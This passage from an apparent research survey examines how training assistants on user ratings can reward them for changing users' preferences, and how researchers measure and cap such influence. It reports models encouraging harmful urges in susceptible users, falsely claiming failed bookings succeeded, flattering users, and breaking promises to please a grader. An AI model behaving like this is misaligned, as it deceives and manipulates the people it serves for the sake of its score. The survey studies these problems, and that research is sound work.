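where s is the present situation, θ her present state of mind and a the assistant's action, while s′ and θ′ are the situation and state of mind that follow. The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), and the small θ means that the same step can get a different score once she has changed.

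The woman will still change if the developer leaves θ out of the model. Training by trial and error can therefore favor actions that increase reward by changing her, even if the developer assumed her preferences were fixed.

Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't tell the three apart. By this definition, the nurse's θ changed when she gave up on medical school, even though she values being a doctor as much as before.

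### Coaching or writing for her

Suppose a month of coaching is worth 1.0 to the woman, both now and later. A month of having the assistant write her reports is worth only 0.4 at first, because she wants to get better at writing. After that month, she has stopped caring about getting better and enjoys the free time, so each further month is worth 1.2.

The better choice over a year depends on which preferences do the judging.

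| Preferences used | Coaching | Writing for her | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting ones | 12.0 | 4.8 | Coaching |
| Her final ones | 12.0 | 14.4 | Writing for her |
| Those she has each month | 12.0 | 13.6 | Writing for her |

In the last row, the first month of writing for her scores 0.4 and each of the other eleven scores 1.2. Training on her later ratings therefore selects the assistant that writes for her, while judging by her starting preferences selects the coach.

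When she rates each month as it happens, the result also depends on how many months of ratings training takes into account. Over n months, coaching earns n and writing for her earns 0.4 + 1.2(n − 1), which is larger only when n is more than 4. Training on four months of ratings or fewer therefore doesn't favor writing for her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. In these cases, a system that maximizes ratings given at the time, over a long enough period, will cause the change if the long-run average reward afterward is higher than any achievable without it.

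Making a system look less far ahead isn't a reliable safeguard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not.

Her 1.2 and her earlier 1.0 may not be comparable, since she may have become easier to please. That's a good reason not to read the numbers as measures of her well-being. But a rating system counts a thumbs-up the same whatever state of mind produced it, so training can still reward the assistant for changing her.

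Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble the last two rows of the table. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use people's preferences at the time. The usual way of training language models on human judgments is closer to using final preferences, because people compare responses after reading them and may already have been swayed by them.

### A pupil who comes to value algebra

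A user's starting preferences may not always be the right ones to use in training. Suppose a 13-year-old values an hour of algebra at 0.3 and an hour of video games at 0.8. After a year of good teaching, he values algebra at 1.2 and games still at 0.8. His starting preferences favor the games, but few people would say his teacher wronged him.

The numbers follow much the same pattern as the woman's, so they don't show why one change seems welcome and the other doesn't. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two mathematically identical cases. In one, a system shows Bob conspiracy theories he doesn't want to see, until he believes them and wants more. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise, which she resents until she has more energy and is glad of it. Anyone who wants the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana needs a reason beyond the numbers, though some people would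 say it should leave Diana alone too.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that many institutions change people's preferences on purpose, such as schools that teach fairness and self-control and health campaigns that discourage smoking. The teacher has an open mandate to do this, but nobody asked the assistant to make the woman care less about writing. The later discussion of limits covers whether a mandate is enough to make influence acceptable.

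Judging an assistant by its user's starting preferences can also trap the user in them. If a therapy chatbot is judged by what a client wanted on the first day, and he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking at that time, it will keep encouraging them even after he might have questioned them. Using starting preferences also doesn't prevent the assistant from influencing its user. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his first ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one while he is miserable.

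### Early experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user ratings does to a model. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

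In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to avoid bad ratings by changing the user's goal instead. It talked people out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

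Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little with the therapy chatbot, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

The experiments used small models from 2024 and simulated users designed to reward bad behavior. They show that a model can learn to find such users through training if they exist, but they don't measure how many real people are like this. Most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns, which left little time to change anyone's preferences. Training over up to ten turns didn't clearly increase the harm, but that training was unstable, so the result is a poor test of Carroll and colleagues' prediction about looking further ahead.

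### Later training on real users

Developers have since reported results from training on real user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a second model to predict which responses would get one, and rewarded the chatbot when the predicted chance was high. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot.

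| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In their introduction, Han and colleagues write that training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still typing.

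This training also roughly halved how often the chatbot ended a message with a follow-up question. Optimizing for approval can therefore make an assistant offer fewer next steps, though one might expect the opposite from a company that wants people to keep chatting.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report testing each change separately. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released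 it because the users who tried it liked it. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

Users' behavior can also serve as feedback. Cursor trains its coding agent on signals such as whether users keep the agent's edits and whether they complain in reply. In a live test, edits survived 2.28% more often and complaints fell by 3.13%. But according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. It did so because this improved its score, which is also why Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions.

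### Siding with the grader

These models may have learned habits that happened to score well, without representing what the scoring process rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models also act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For other copies, the documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task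 only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In similar tests of coding style, models increasingly sided with the grader over users as training went on, but their choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that training made the models defer more to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

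However, a grader is often just software that runs tests on code. An assistant could lead a user to care less about good writing over a month, but such software has no preferences to change. A model that favors the grader over a user is ignoring the user's preferences, which is a different problem from changing them.

The two problems combine when the grader's scores come from users' reactions. Meta's heart-predicting model is such a grader, and Han and colleagues found it poor at telling true answers from false ones. If a model learned to aim for high scores from this grader, it would have an incentive to influence users wherever this raised the predicted number of hearts. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

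### What tutors and assistants are rewarded for

A good objective for a tutor is the student's score on a later test taken without help. Without cheating, the tutor can raise that score only by changing the student. An assistant's score on the usual objectives can also rise when its user changes, but the user might not want that change.

| Objective | What it rewards | How a change in the user could raise it |
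|---|---|---|
| Later test without help | Skill she keeps | She learns |
| Ratings | Responses she likes at the time | She becomes easier to please |
| Retention | Coming back | She becomes less able or willing to manage alone |
| Task completion | Finished work | She settles for an easier goal |

Users' ratings of a chatbot's messages correlate with whether they keep using it. Han and colleagues found that when the share of messages a new user marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that one causes the other, because people who already liked the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

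A tutor's objective suits an assistant only when the user wants to learn. Scoring the assistant on how well the woman can write a report alone after six months would favor coaching her. But if she had only ever wanted the reports done, that score would penalize the assistant for doing what she asked.

Tutors can have bad objectives too. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor whose reward combines how often a simulated student solves the problem after the conversation with how well other models rate the teaching. Without the teaching rating, the researchers would expect the tutor to give away many answers, since a student who has just seen the answer can repeat it. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) also combines a teaching rating with a reward for student success, measured by whether the student's next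 message is correct. That is a weak substitute for a test weeks later, and this student was also simulated.

Rewarding a tutor for the number of skills its students master could also go wrong. The ninth-grader reached mastery after three correct answers in a row. A student who lacks the skill, and learns nothing along the way, has a 0.8% chance of guessing three ordinary problems correctly (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but a 12.5% chance if the questions are true-or-false. If the tutor could switch to true-or-false questions while its formula still assumed a guess rate of 0.2, it would report more mastery without teaching anything.

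A tutor rewarded for engagement might give students stars for repeating solved problems, like the stars in Lynnette that competed with learning algebra. It would then change its users' goals in much the same way as the assistant that writes reports.

### Which steps researchers have observed

The argument that training rewards assistants for changing their users has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

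| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Using an assistant can change what people want or believe | Observed in randomized trials |
| Developers train on users' reactions | Observed at Meta, OpenAI and Cursor |
| This training can favor approval over real help | Observed with real users |
| Models learn to single out susceptible users | Observed only with simulated users |
| Models act on beliefs about what their grader rewards | Observed in o3, with a grader that wasn't a user |
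| Training selects behavior because it changes users' preferences | Predicted |

The nearest evidence for the last step is another simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the chatbot better ratings afterward, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

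Meta's experiment couldn't have detected such an effect, because it counted hearts and didn't track whether anyone's preferences changed. A heart also rewards a single message, whereas writing the woman's reports brings a benefit only from the fifth month. Retention covers a longer period, and Han and colleagues suggest exploring it as a training signal. They also warn that long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a model's responses, which makes it difficult for now to train an assistant on them.

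## Measuring how far an assistant has moved its user

To find out whether an assistant has changed someone's goals, researchers need a record of what that person wanted before and after using it. They also need a comparison with similar people who used a different assistant or none, because people often change their minds about jobs and families for other reasons.

### From the first question to a choice made alone

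Suppose a researcher suspects that an assistant's offers to draft resignation letters make people want to leave their jobs. She recruits 800 people who have recently missed a promotion. Before they talk to the assistant, she asks what they hope their working life will be like in a year. She also has them rate how much they want to stay, ask for a meeting, transfer or resign. The ratings are easy to compare later, and the answers to the open question may include goals she didn't think to list.

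She then randomly gives half of them an assistant that offers letters and the other half the same assistant without the offers. If she also made one version warmer, she couldn't tell whether the offers or the tone caused a difference.

Everyone answers the questions again right after the conversation and three months later. An effect that appears only in the immediate answers may be a passing mood. She also finds out what people do without the assistant: who resigned, who applied elsewhere, and how they approach their next decision about work. The difference in resignation rates between the two halves is a suggestion effect, but on a far more serious decision than whether to accept a draft.

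Published trials have carried out parts of this procedure. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average was £25.80 among those who first discussed it with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. None of the differences was significant, but a modest effect is still possible. The results are compatible with AI advice doing anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1, compared with no advice.

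*Tailored to you* describes a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days in a row. The trial varied whether the chatbot remembered their earlier conversations, had a summary of their questionnaire answers, or had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't separate the effect of those conversations from the effect of thinking about relationships daily.

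People's behavior can also reveal attachment that they might not report. Kirk and colleagues ended their trials on warm and cold models by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Among participants who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in this group as among people who had talked to it only once.

### The distance from a baseline

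Kanwal and Tran define an assistant's influence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(average θ with the assistant, average θ with the baseline)

where θ is the state of a person's preferences at that time and d is a measure of distance. Adding up Δ(t) over the whole period gives the total influence, which they use to set influence budgets. Nobody can observe θ directly, so they suggest that researchers can instead compare the choices people make when facing the same decision.

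One of the distances they mention is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. Suppose that people without the offers split 50/50 between leaving and staying, while people with the offers split 80/20. The midpoint between these is 65/35. The distance of each group from the midpoint is

without offers: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) = 0.068

with offers: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.078

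and the average of the two is about 0.073 bits. The scale runs from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when the groups have no choices in common. A value of 0.073 may look tiny for a shift of 30 percentage points. It reflects how little one person's choice reveals about which assistant they used: someone guessing from that choice alone would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

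The measure ignores direction, so a shift from 50/50 to 20/80 would also score 0.073. It also gives more weight to changes in rare choices. If the share who resign rises from 2% to 12%, the distance is 0.031 bits, but a rise from 45% to 55% gives only 0.007. That may be reasonable, since resignations become six times as common in the first case and only slightly more common in the second. Chance alone also produces some distance. Two groups of 100 people, each expected to split 50/50, would be about 0.004 bits apart on average. For these reasons, the plain percentages are worth reporting as well.

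### Changes that cancel out

Kanwal and Tran's formula takes averages before it measures distance, so it can miss large changes in individual users. For example, every user's wish to leave might start at 50 out of 100 and stay there without the assistant. If the assistant moves half of the users to 20 and the other half to 80, the average is still 50 and the formula gives zero, although everyone has moved 30 points.

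Comparing the two groups' full distributions of ratings would solve this. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them would be 1 bit, the maximum, because the groups have no ratings in common.

But the divergence can be zero even when the assistant has changed everyone's mind. Suppose 50 of 100 people want to leave and 50 want to stay, and the assistant talks each of them into the opposite. The split is still 50/50. To detect the change, a researcher needs each person's answers before and after, and has to compare how many people switched with the assistant and without it. If 10% switch without the assistant and 60% switch with it, the assistant has changed the outcome for at least half of the people who used it.

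Individual changes can be much larger than the average suggests. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent tried to push people toward a negative belief. Participants moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points when an interface exposed the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The standard deviation in that second group was about 23 points, so many people must have moved much further than 3.3 points in one direction or the other. Some of this spread may come from people using the scale inconsistently.

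In Maier and colleagues' trial, five people changed their planned donation by more than £50 after getting advice. Two had talked to the AI, and they cut their donations by £96 and £73. The other three had talked to a person. Two of them cut their donations by £97 and £56, and the third raised it by £72. The group without advice answered only once, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their donation this much without advice.

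Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, avoided much of this problem by counting cases where a person became surer of a view they already leaned toward separately from cases where they switched to the opposite side.

### Choosing the baseline

How far an assistant has moved its user depends on what the researcher compares the assistant with. Suppose a large number of people like the woman who uses an assistant for her reports at work. After six months with the assistant, 50% of them still want to write their own reports. The table shows invented results for four possible baselines.

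| Baseline | Still want to write their own reports | Difference with the assistant | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 20 points lower | 0.030 bits |
| Neutral assistant that never offers to write | 45% | 5 points higher | 0.002 bits |
| Human adviser, such as a helpful colleague | 50% | None | 0 bits |
| Writing tutor | 90% | 40 points lower | 0.147 bits |

The same assistant seems to discourage people from writing, encourage them slightly, make no difference, or discourage them a lot, depending on what it is compared with. All four results can be correct because each measures a different effect. An employer deciding whether to introduce the assistant would compare it with having no assistant, while a developer deciding whether to remove its offers would compare it with the neutral version. A colleague is a sensible baseline if people would otherwise ask one.

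Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. But a tutor tries to change students, so most of the 40-point gap between the assistant and the tutor could come from the tutor's influence. A large gap therefore doesn't show that the assistant has changed its users much.

Each baseline also has practical problems. People who aren't given the assistant may use a different one. A human adviser may not seem human. In Maier and colleagues' trial, only 64% of the people who talked to a person believed that they had, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive them. And an assistant chosen for comparison may not be neutral. When Cheng and colleagues tested agreeable replies to imagined conflicts, they compared them with replies that matched the human consensus, which also takes a side.

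Neutrality is easier to define in a puzzle. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used GPT with its default behavior became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, but that increase could have come from practice alone. The paper therefore compares the AI conditions with a group that saw random sequences fitting the true rule, including some that contradicted people's expectations.

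Kirk and colleagues' results show how much the baseline can matter in a real trial. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with the AI had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had discussed politics. But compared with people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional-topics group was doing no worse and the politics group was doing better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit without directly harming them. The comparison between trials is weaker than the one between topics because they hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

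Akbulut and colleagues used a persuasive baseline, a set of cards that favored one side. In their health experiments, these cards worked unusually well, and one version of the AI strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. The same AI might have looked quite persuasive if the comparison group had read nothing.

### Questions that influence the answer

Asking someone about a goal can change it. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. Similarly, asking people whether they want to resign could suggest the idea to someone who had never considered it. One way to detect this effect is to ask only a random half of the participants beforehand and compare the two halves' answers at the end.

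Maier and colleagues asked people to name a provisional donation before they got advice, but the group without advice went straight to its final decision. Any difference between people who got advice and people who didn't could therefore come partly from having already named a figure. The comparison between AI and human advisers doesn't have this problem, because both groups named a provisional donation first.

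People are also poor judges of whether something has influenced them. MetaTutor's students, for example, often misjudged how its prompting had changed. In the donation trial, an automated grader classified 87% of the AI advisers as endorsing the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Participants who found their adviser more agreeable, whether AI or human, also tended to find it less manipulative. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people whose model couldn't access earlier conversations still rated it 13 points more personalized if it was warm.

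Asking users questions that have right answers may measure an assistant's influence better than asking whether they felt pushed. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for evaluating how AI agents affect their users' agency, suggests testing whether users can accurately explain why the agent recommended something and what the alternatives were. It also proposes checking whether repeated support leaves people more or less able to act independently.

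User satisfaction can't replace these measures, because it can rise while results get worse. Similarly, Atkinson's students did best during practice with the method that taught them least. Preference models, which predict people's preferences and score replies during training, have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested one on invented requests. Although its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. This could be a flaw in how developers collect preferences, but Sharma and colleagues note that people may really want to hand over some decisions.

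### Following people for months

Many changes in what someone wants take longer than a single conversation to appear. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should treat a language model as an intervention and measure its effects on people over time, as psychologists do with other interventions. They compare three ways of collecting evidence of these effects.

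| Method | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Can show what caused a change | People drop out, know that researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study of ordinary use | Shows how people really behave | Can't establish causes, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Can test harmful situations safely | Becomes unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks missing from the training data |

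Field studies make it hard to identify causes. In Sharma and colleagues' records of user feedback, for example, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but different users may also have started sending feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. The records aren't enough to determine which of these explains the increase.

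The timing of conversations matters too. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the topic, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may be a sign of growing risk. An evaluation that only counts words or messages would treat the two cases alike.

People's goals also change over months for reasons unrelated to AI. The man who missed his promotion might have a child, move to another city or get a new manager. In a randomized trial, such events should be about equally common in every group, so they don't bias the comparison much, but they make a modest effect harder to detect.

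Dropout is often worse, because the people who leave may be the ones the assistant affected most. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. The researchers tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) responded. Suppose 40% of those 439 had become lonelier. The figure for the whole group could then be anywhere from 15%, if none of the missing people had, to 78%, if all of them had. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left.

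Long trials also have to recruit more people because some participants drop out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who want to leave their jobs, a researcher needs about 355 people per group at the end. If 37% return after a year, she has to start with about 960 per group.

A developer could reduce some of these problems by randomly varying a feature for ordinary users and, for months, following those who agree to be studied. People would use the assistant for their own purposes, and the developer could still tell what the feature caused. Meta already randomized real users in its experiment with hearts, but it didn't ask about their goals.

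### What the benchmarks score

Trials like these are slow, so many researchers test the model's behavior instead. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six kinds of behavior that they consider supportive of human agency. For each behavior, a language model wrote messages from simulated users, and the researchers selected 500 of these messages. Another language model graded each reply, starting at ten points and subtracting for faults.

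| Behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an odd priority, such as palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
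| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover current ones. A developer's models could score well on one behavior and badly on another. Anthropic's, for example, were the most supportive overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation.

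A high score is not good for every user. Someone who wants a quick answer may prefer a sensible guess to a clarifying question. Cursor's coding agent learned to ask unnecessary questions because doing so improved its own score. People also disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people graded some of the replies, they agreed only weakly with one another, and the automated grader was closer to their average than individual people were. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the results as an objective measure of agency or as a score to maximize.

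The benchmark would probably miss the offer of a resignation letter. In its test of important decisions, people ask the model to decide for them and say they will act on its answer, but the man only asked about notice periods. Each test is also a single message, so it can't detect influence that builds gradually.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 809 measures, using longer conversations of six turns each, again with simulated users and an automated grader. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for beneficial behavior, but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the grader. One of the harmful behaviors is completing a student's task without teaching anything. Counting this as harmful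 makes sense for a student, but the same rule would penalize an assistant for writing a report that its user simply wanted done.

Agents that act for their users face pressure from other companies too. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests whether a personal agent stays loyal to its user when it works through a platform with different interests. It changes one pressure at a time to measure how much each affects the agent. Across 17 models, requests for the user's data and the user's own rules about consent affected the agents more than the order in which the platform ranked its options. All the users and platforms are synthetic, so the results show effects on the agent's behavior, not on any person's goals.

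### From a model's behavior to a person's choices

A model can behave worse in a test without having more effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both the model's behavior and its effect in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They also told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and another not to deceive people. A third group of participants read slanted cards. The researchers measured people's beliefs before and afterward, and gave them chances to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

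In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. A benchmark that counted tactics would have rated the first version more than three times as manipulative. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Both had more effect than the cards on three of the four measures.

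Some tactics may backfire. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups. The model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone, so the tactic didn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

The model's effect also varied by subject and country. The model was most persuasive about investments and least persuasive about health, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. A developer would therefore learn little about the model's effect on Indian investors by testing only British voters.

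Testing a model by itself can also give a wrong idea of what it tells people. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In real conversations, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and participants found it much more convincing, but they didn't donate significantly more or less.

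## Limiting influence while keeping the assistant useful

A developer that can measure how much an assistant influences its users can also set a limit on that influence. The limit has to allow influence that people want, because an assistant that never changed anyone's mind couldn't teach, correct a mistake or help someone think through a decision.

### The influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget with two caps. Both use Δ(t), the distance from the baseline at time t:

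Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is the total budget over T sessions, and δ is the greatest distance allowed at any one moment.

Suppose a developer measures how much users want to leave their jobs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the assistant, the average stays at 0.30. With it, the average is 0.32 after one session and rises by another 0.02 in each of the next nine.

| Session | Distance from baseline | Running total |
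|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

If the cap δ is 0.20 and the total budget B is 1, the assistant stays within the cap at every moment but exceeds the budget in the tenth session.

The cap at each moment limits how far users are from the baseline, because Δ(t) measures that distance and not how far they have moved since the last session. Kanwal and Tran write that the cap limits the speed of change, but an assistant that pushed users 0.20 away in the first session and then left them there would meet it, even though they had moved ten times as fast as in the table.

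A limit on speed has to compare one session with the next. When preferences are scores, a developer could define the gap

g(t) = average with the assistant − average with the baseline

and require that

|g(t) − g(t − 1)| ≤ s

With s at 0.05, the slow drift passes and the sudden push fails. The gap has to keep its plus or minus sign. Without the sign, if users went from 0.20 above the baseline to 0.20 below it in one session, the gap would show no change, although they had moved 0.40.

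The total budget also counts a lasting change again in every session, which is a less obvious flaw. If one conversation moves users by 0.05 and they stay there, the running total passes 1 in session 21, even if the assistant has had no further influence. Any lasting effect, including that of good advice, will eventually exceed a fixed budget. Setting the budget per session would avoid this.

An assistant also can't use the budget to check whether it has gone too far with one particular user, since nobody knows what that user would have wanted without the assistant. The budget is better suited to testing a version of an assistant on groups of people before release. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it on anyone, and they don't say how large the caps should be.

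### Conditions that go with the budget

A budget limits good and bad changes alike, so Kanwal and Tran add other conditions. One is that people, looking back, should endorse what happened. This condition fails if a person, judging by her preferences at the end of the period, would clearly have preferred another course that was readily available.

This condition is weak by itself because users may be judging by preferences the assistant helped form. The assistant that wrote the woman's reports for a year would easily meet it, since by the end she was glad to have the free time. The budget could still rule out that assistant if, without it, women like her would have kept wanting to write.

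Another condition is that the expected error in each factual belief that shapes what a person wants must not grow from one step to the next. The nurse's estimate of her chance of becoming a doctor fell from 0.40 to 0.15. Suppose we measure her error as the squared gap between her estimate and the real chance. If good data put the real chance at 0.35, her error rises from 0.0025 to 0.04, and the assistant has broken the condition. If the real chance is 0.10, her error falls from 0.09 to 0.0025, and the assistant has helped her, although she gives up medical school in both cases.

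The condition applies to what the user believes rather than what the assistant says, so it would cover an assistant that misled the nurse with true but one-sided stories. Kanwal and Tran limit the condition to factual errors, leave out moral disagreements, and advise caution where there is little evidence.

Correcting users' mistaken beliefs can conflict with the budget for influencing their preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite their own earlier research, which found that students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed when those theories were corrected. If a developer measures preferences through people's choices, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, every correction that changes a choice uses up some of the budget. The developer would have to decide whether accurate corrections should count toward it.

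Kanwal and Tran also want an assistant to keep the user's options open when it is unsure what the user wants. They don't write this as a formula, but they point to a measure called empowerment, roughly how much control a person's actions give them over what happens next. When each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. The man who missed his promotion can stay quiet, ask for a meeting, seek a transfer or resign, so his empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If sending the letter leaves him with only two options, his empowerment falls to 1 bit.

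The measure counts all of his options, whether or not he wants them. Someone who has thought for a year and decided to leave loses nothing he values by closing off the other three. The condition therefore depends on how uncertain the assistant is about his aims. The less it knows, the more reason it has to avoid pushing him toward a step he can't take back.

### No worse than doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter test that needs no budget. They call a policy, meaning a rule for how the system acts, unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the user could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

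expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, they would choose one for which no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

In the example of the woman's reports, suppose a month without any assistant is worth 0.8 to her, whether or not she still cares about writing well.

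| Policy for a year | Judged by her starting preferences | Judged by her final preferences | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 9.6 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Coaching her | 12.0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Writing for her | 4.8 | 14.4 | No |

The result seems right here, but the same test would rule out teaching algebra to the 13-year-old who came to value it. The test counts only his starting preferences, and by those he is better off if the teacher leaves him alone, however glad he is later.

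Inaction always passes, because it can't be worse than itself. Any other policy fails if the person would object to it in even one of the states of mind she could reach. Suppose that in each state of mind she has a 90% chance of approving a given policy, independently of the others. With ten states of mind, the policy has a 35% chance of passing, and with 50 the chance is about 0.5%. Real preferences aren't independent, but the more ways a person might change, the harder it is to find a policy she would accept however she changed.

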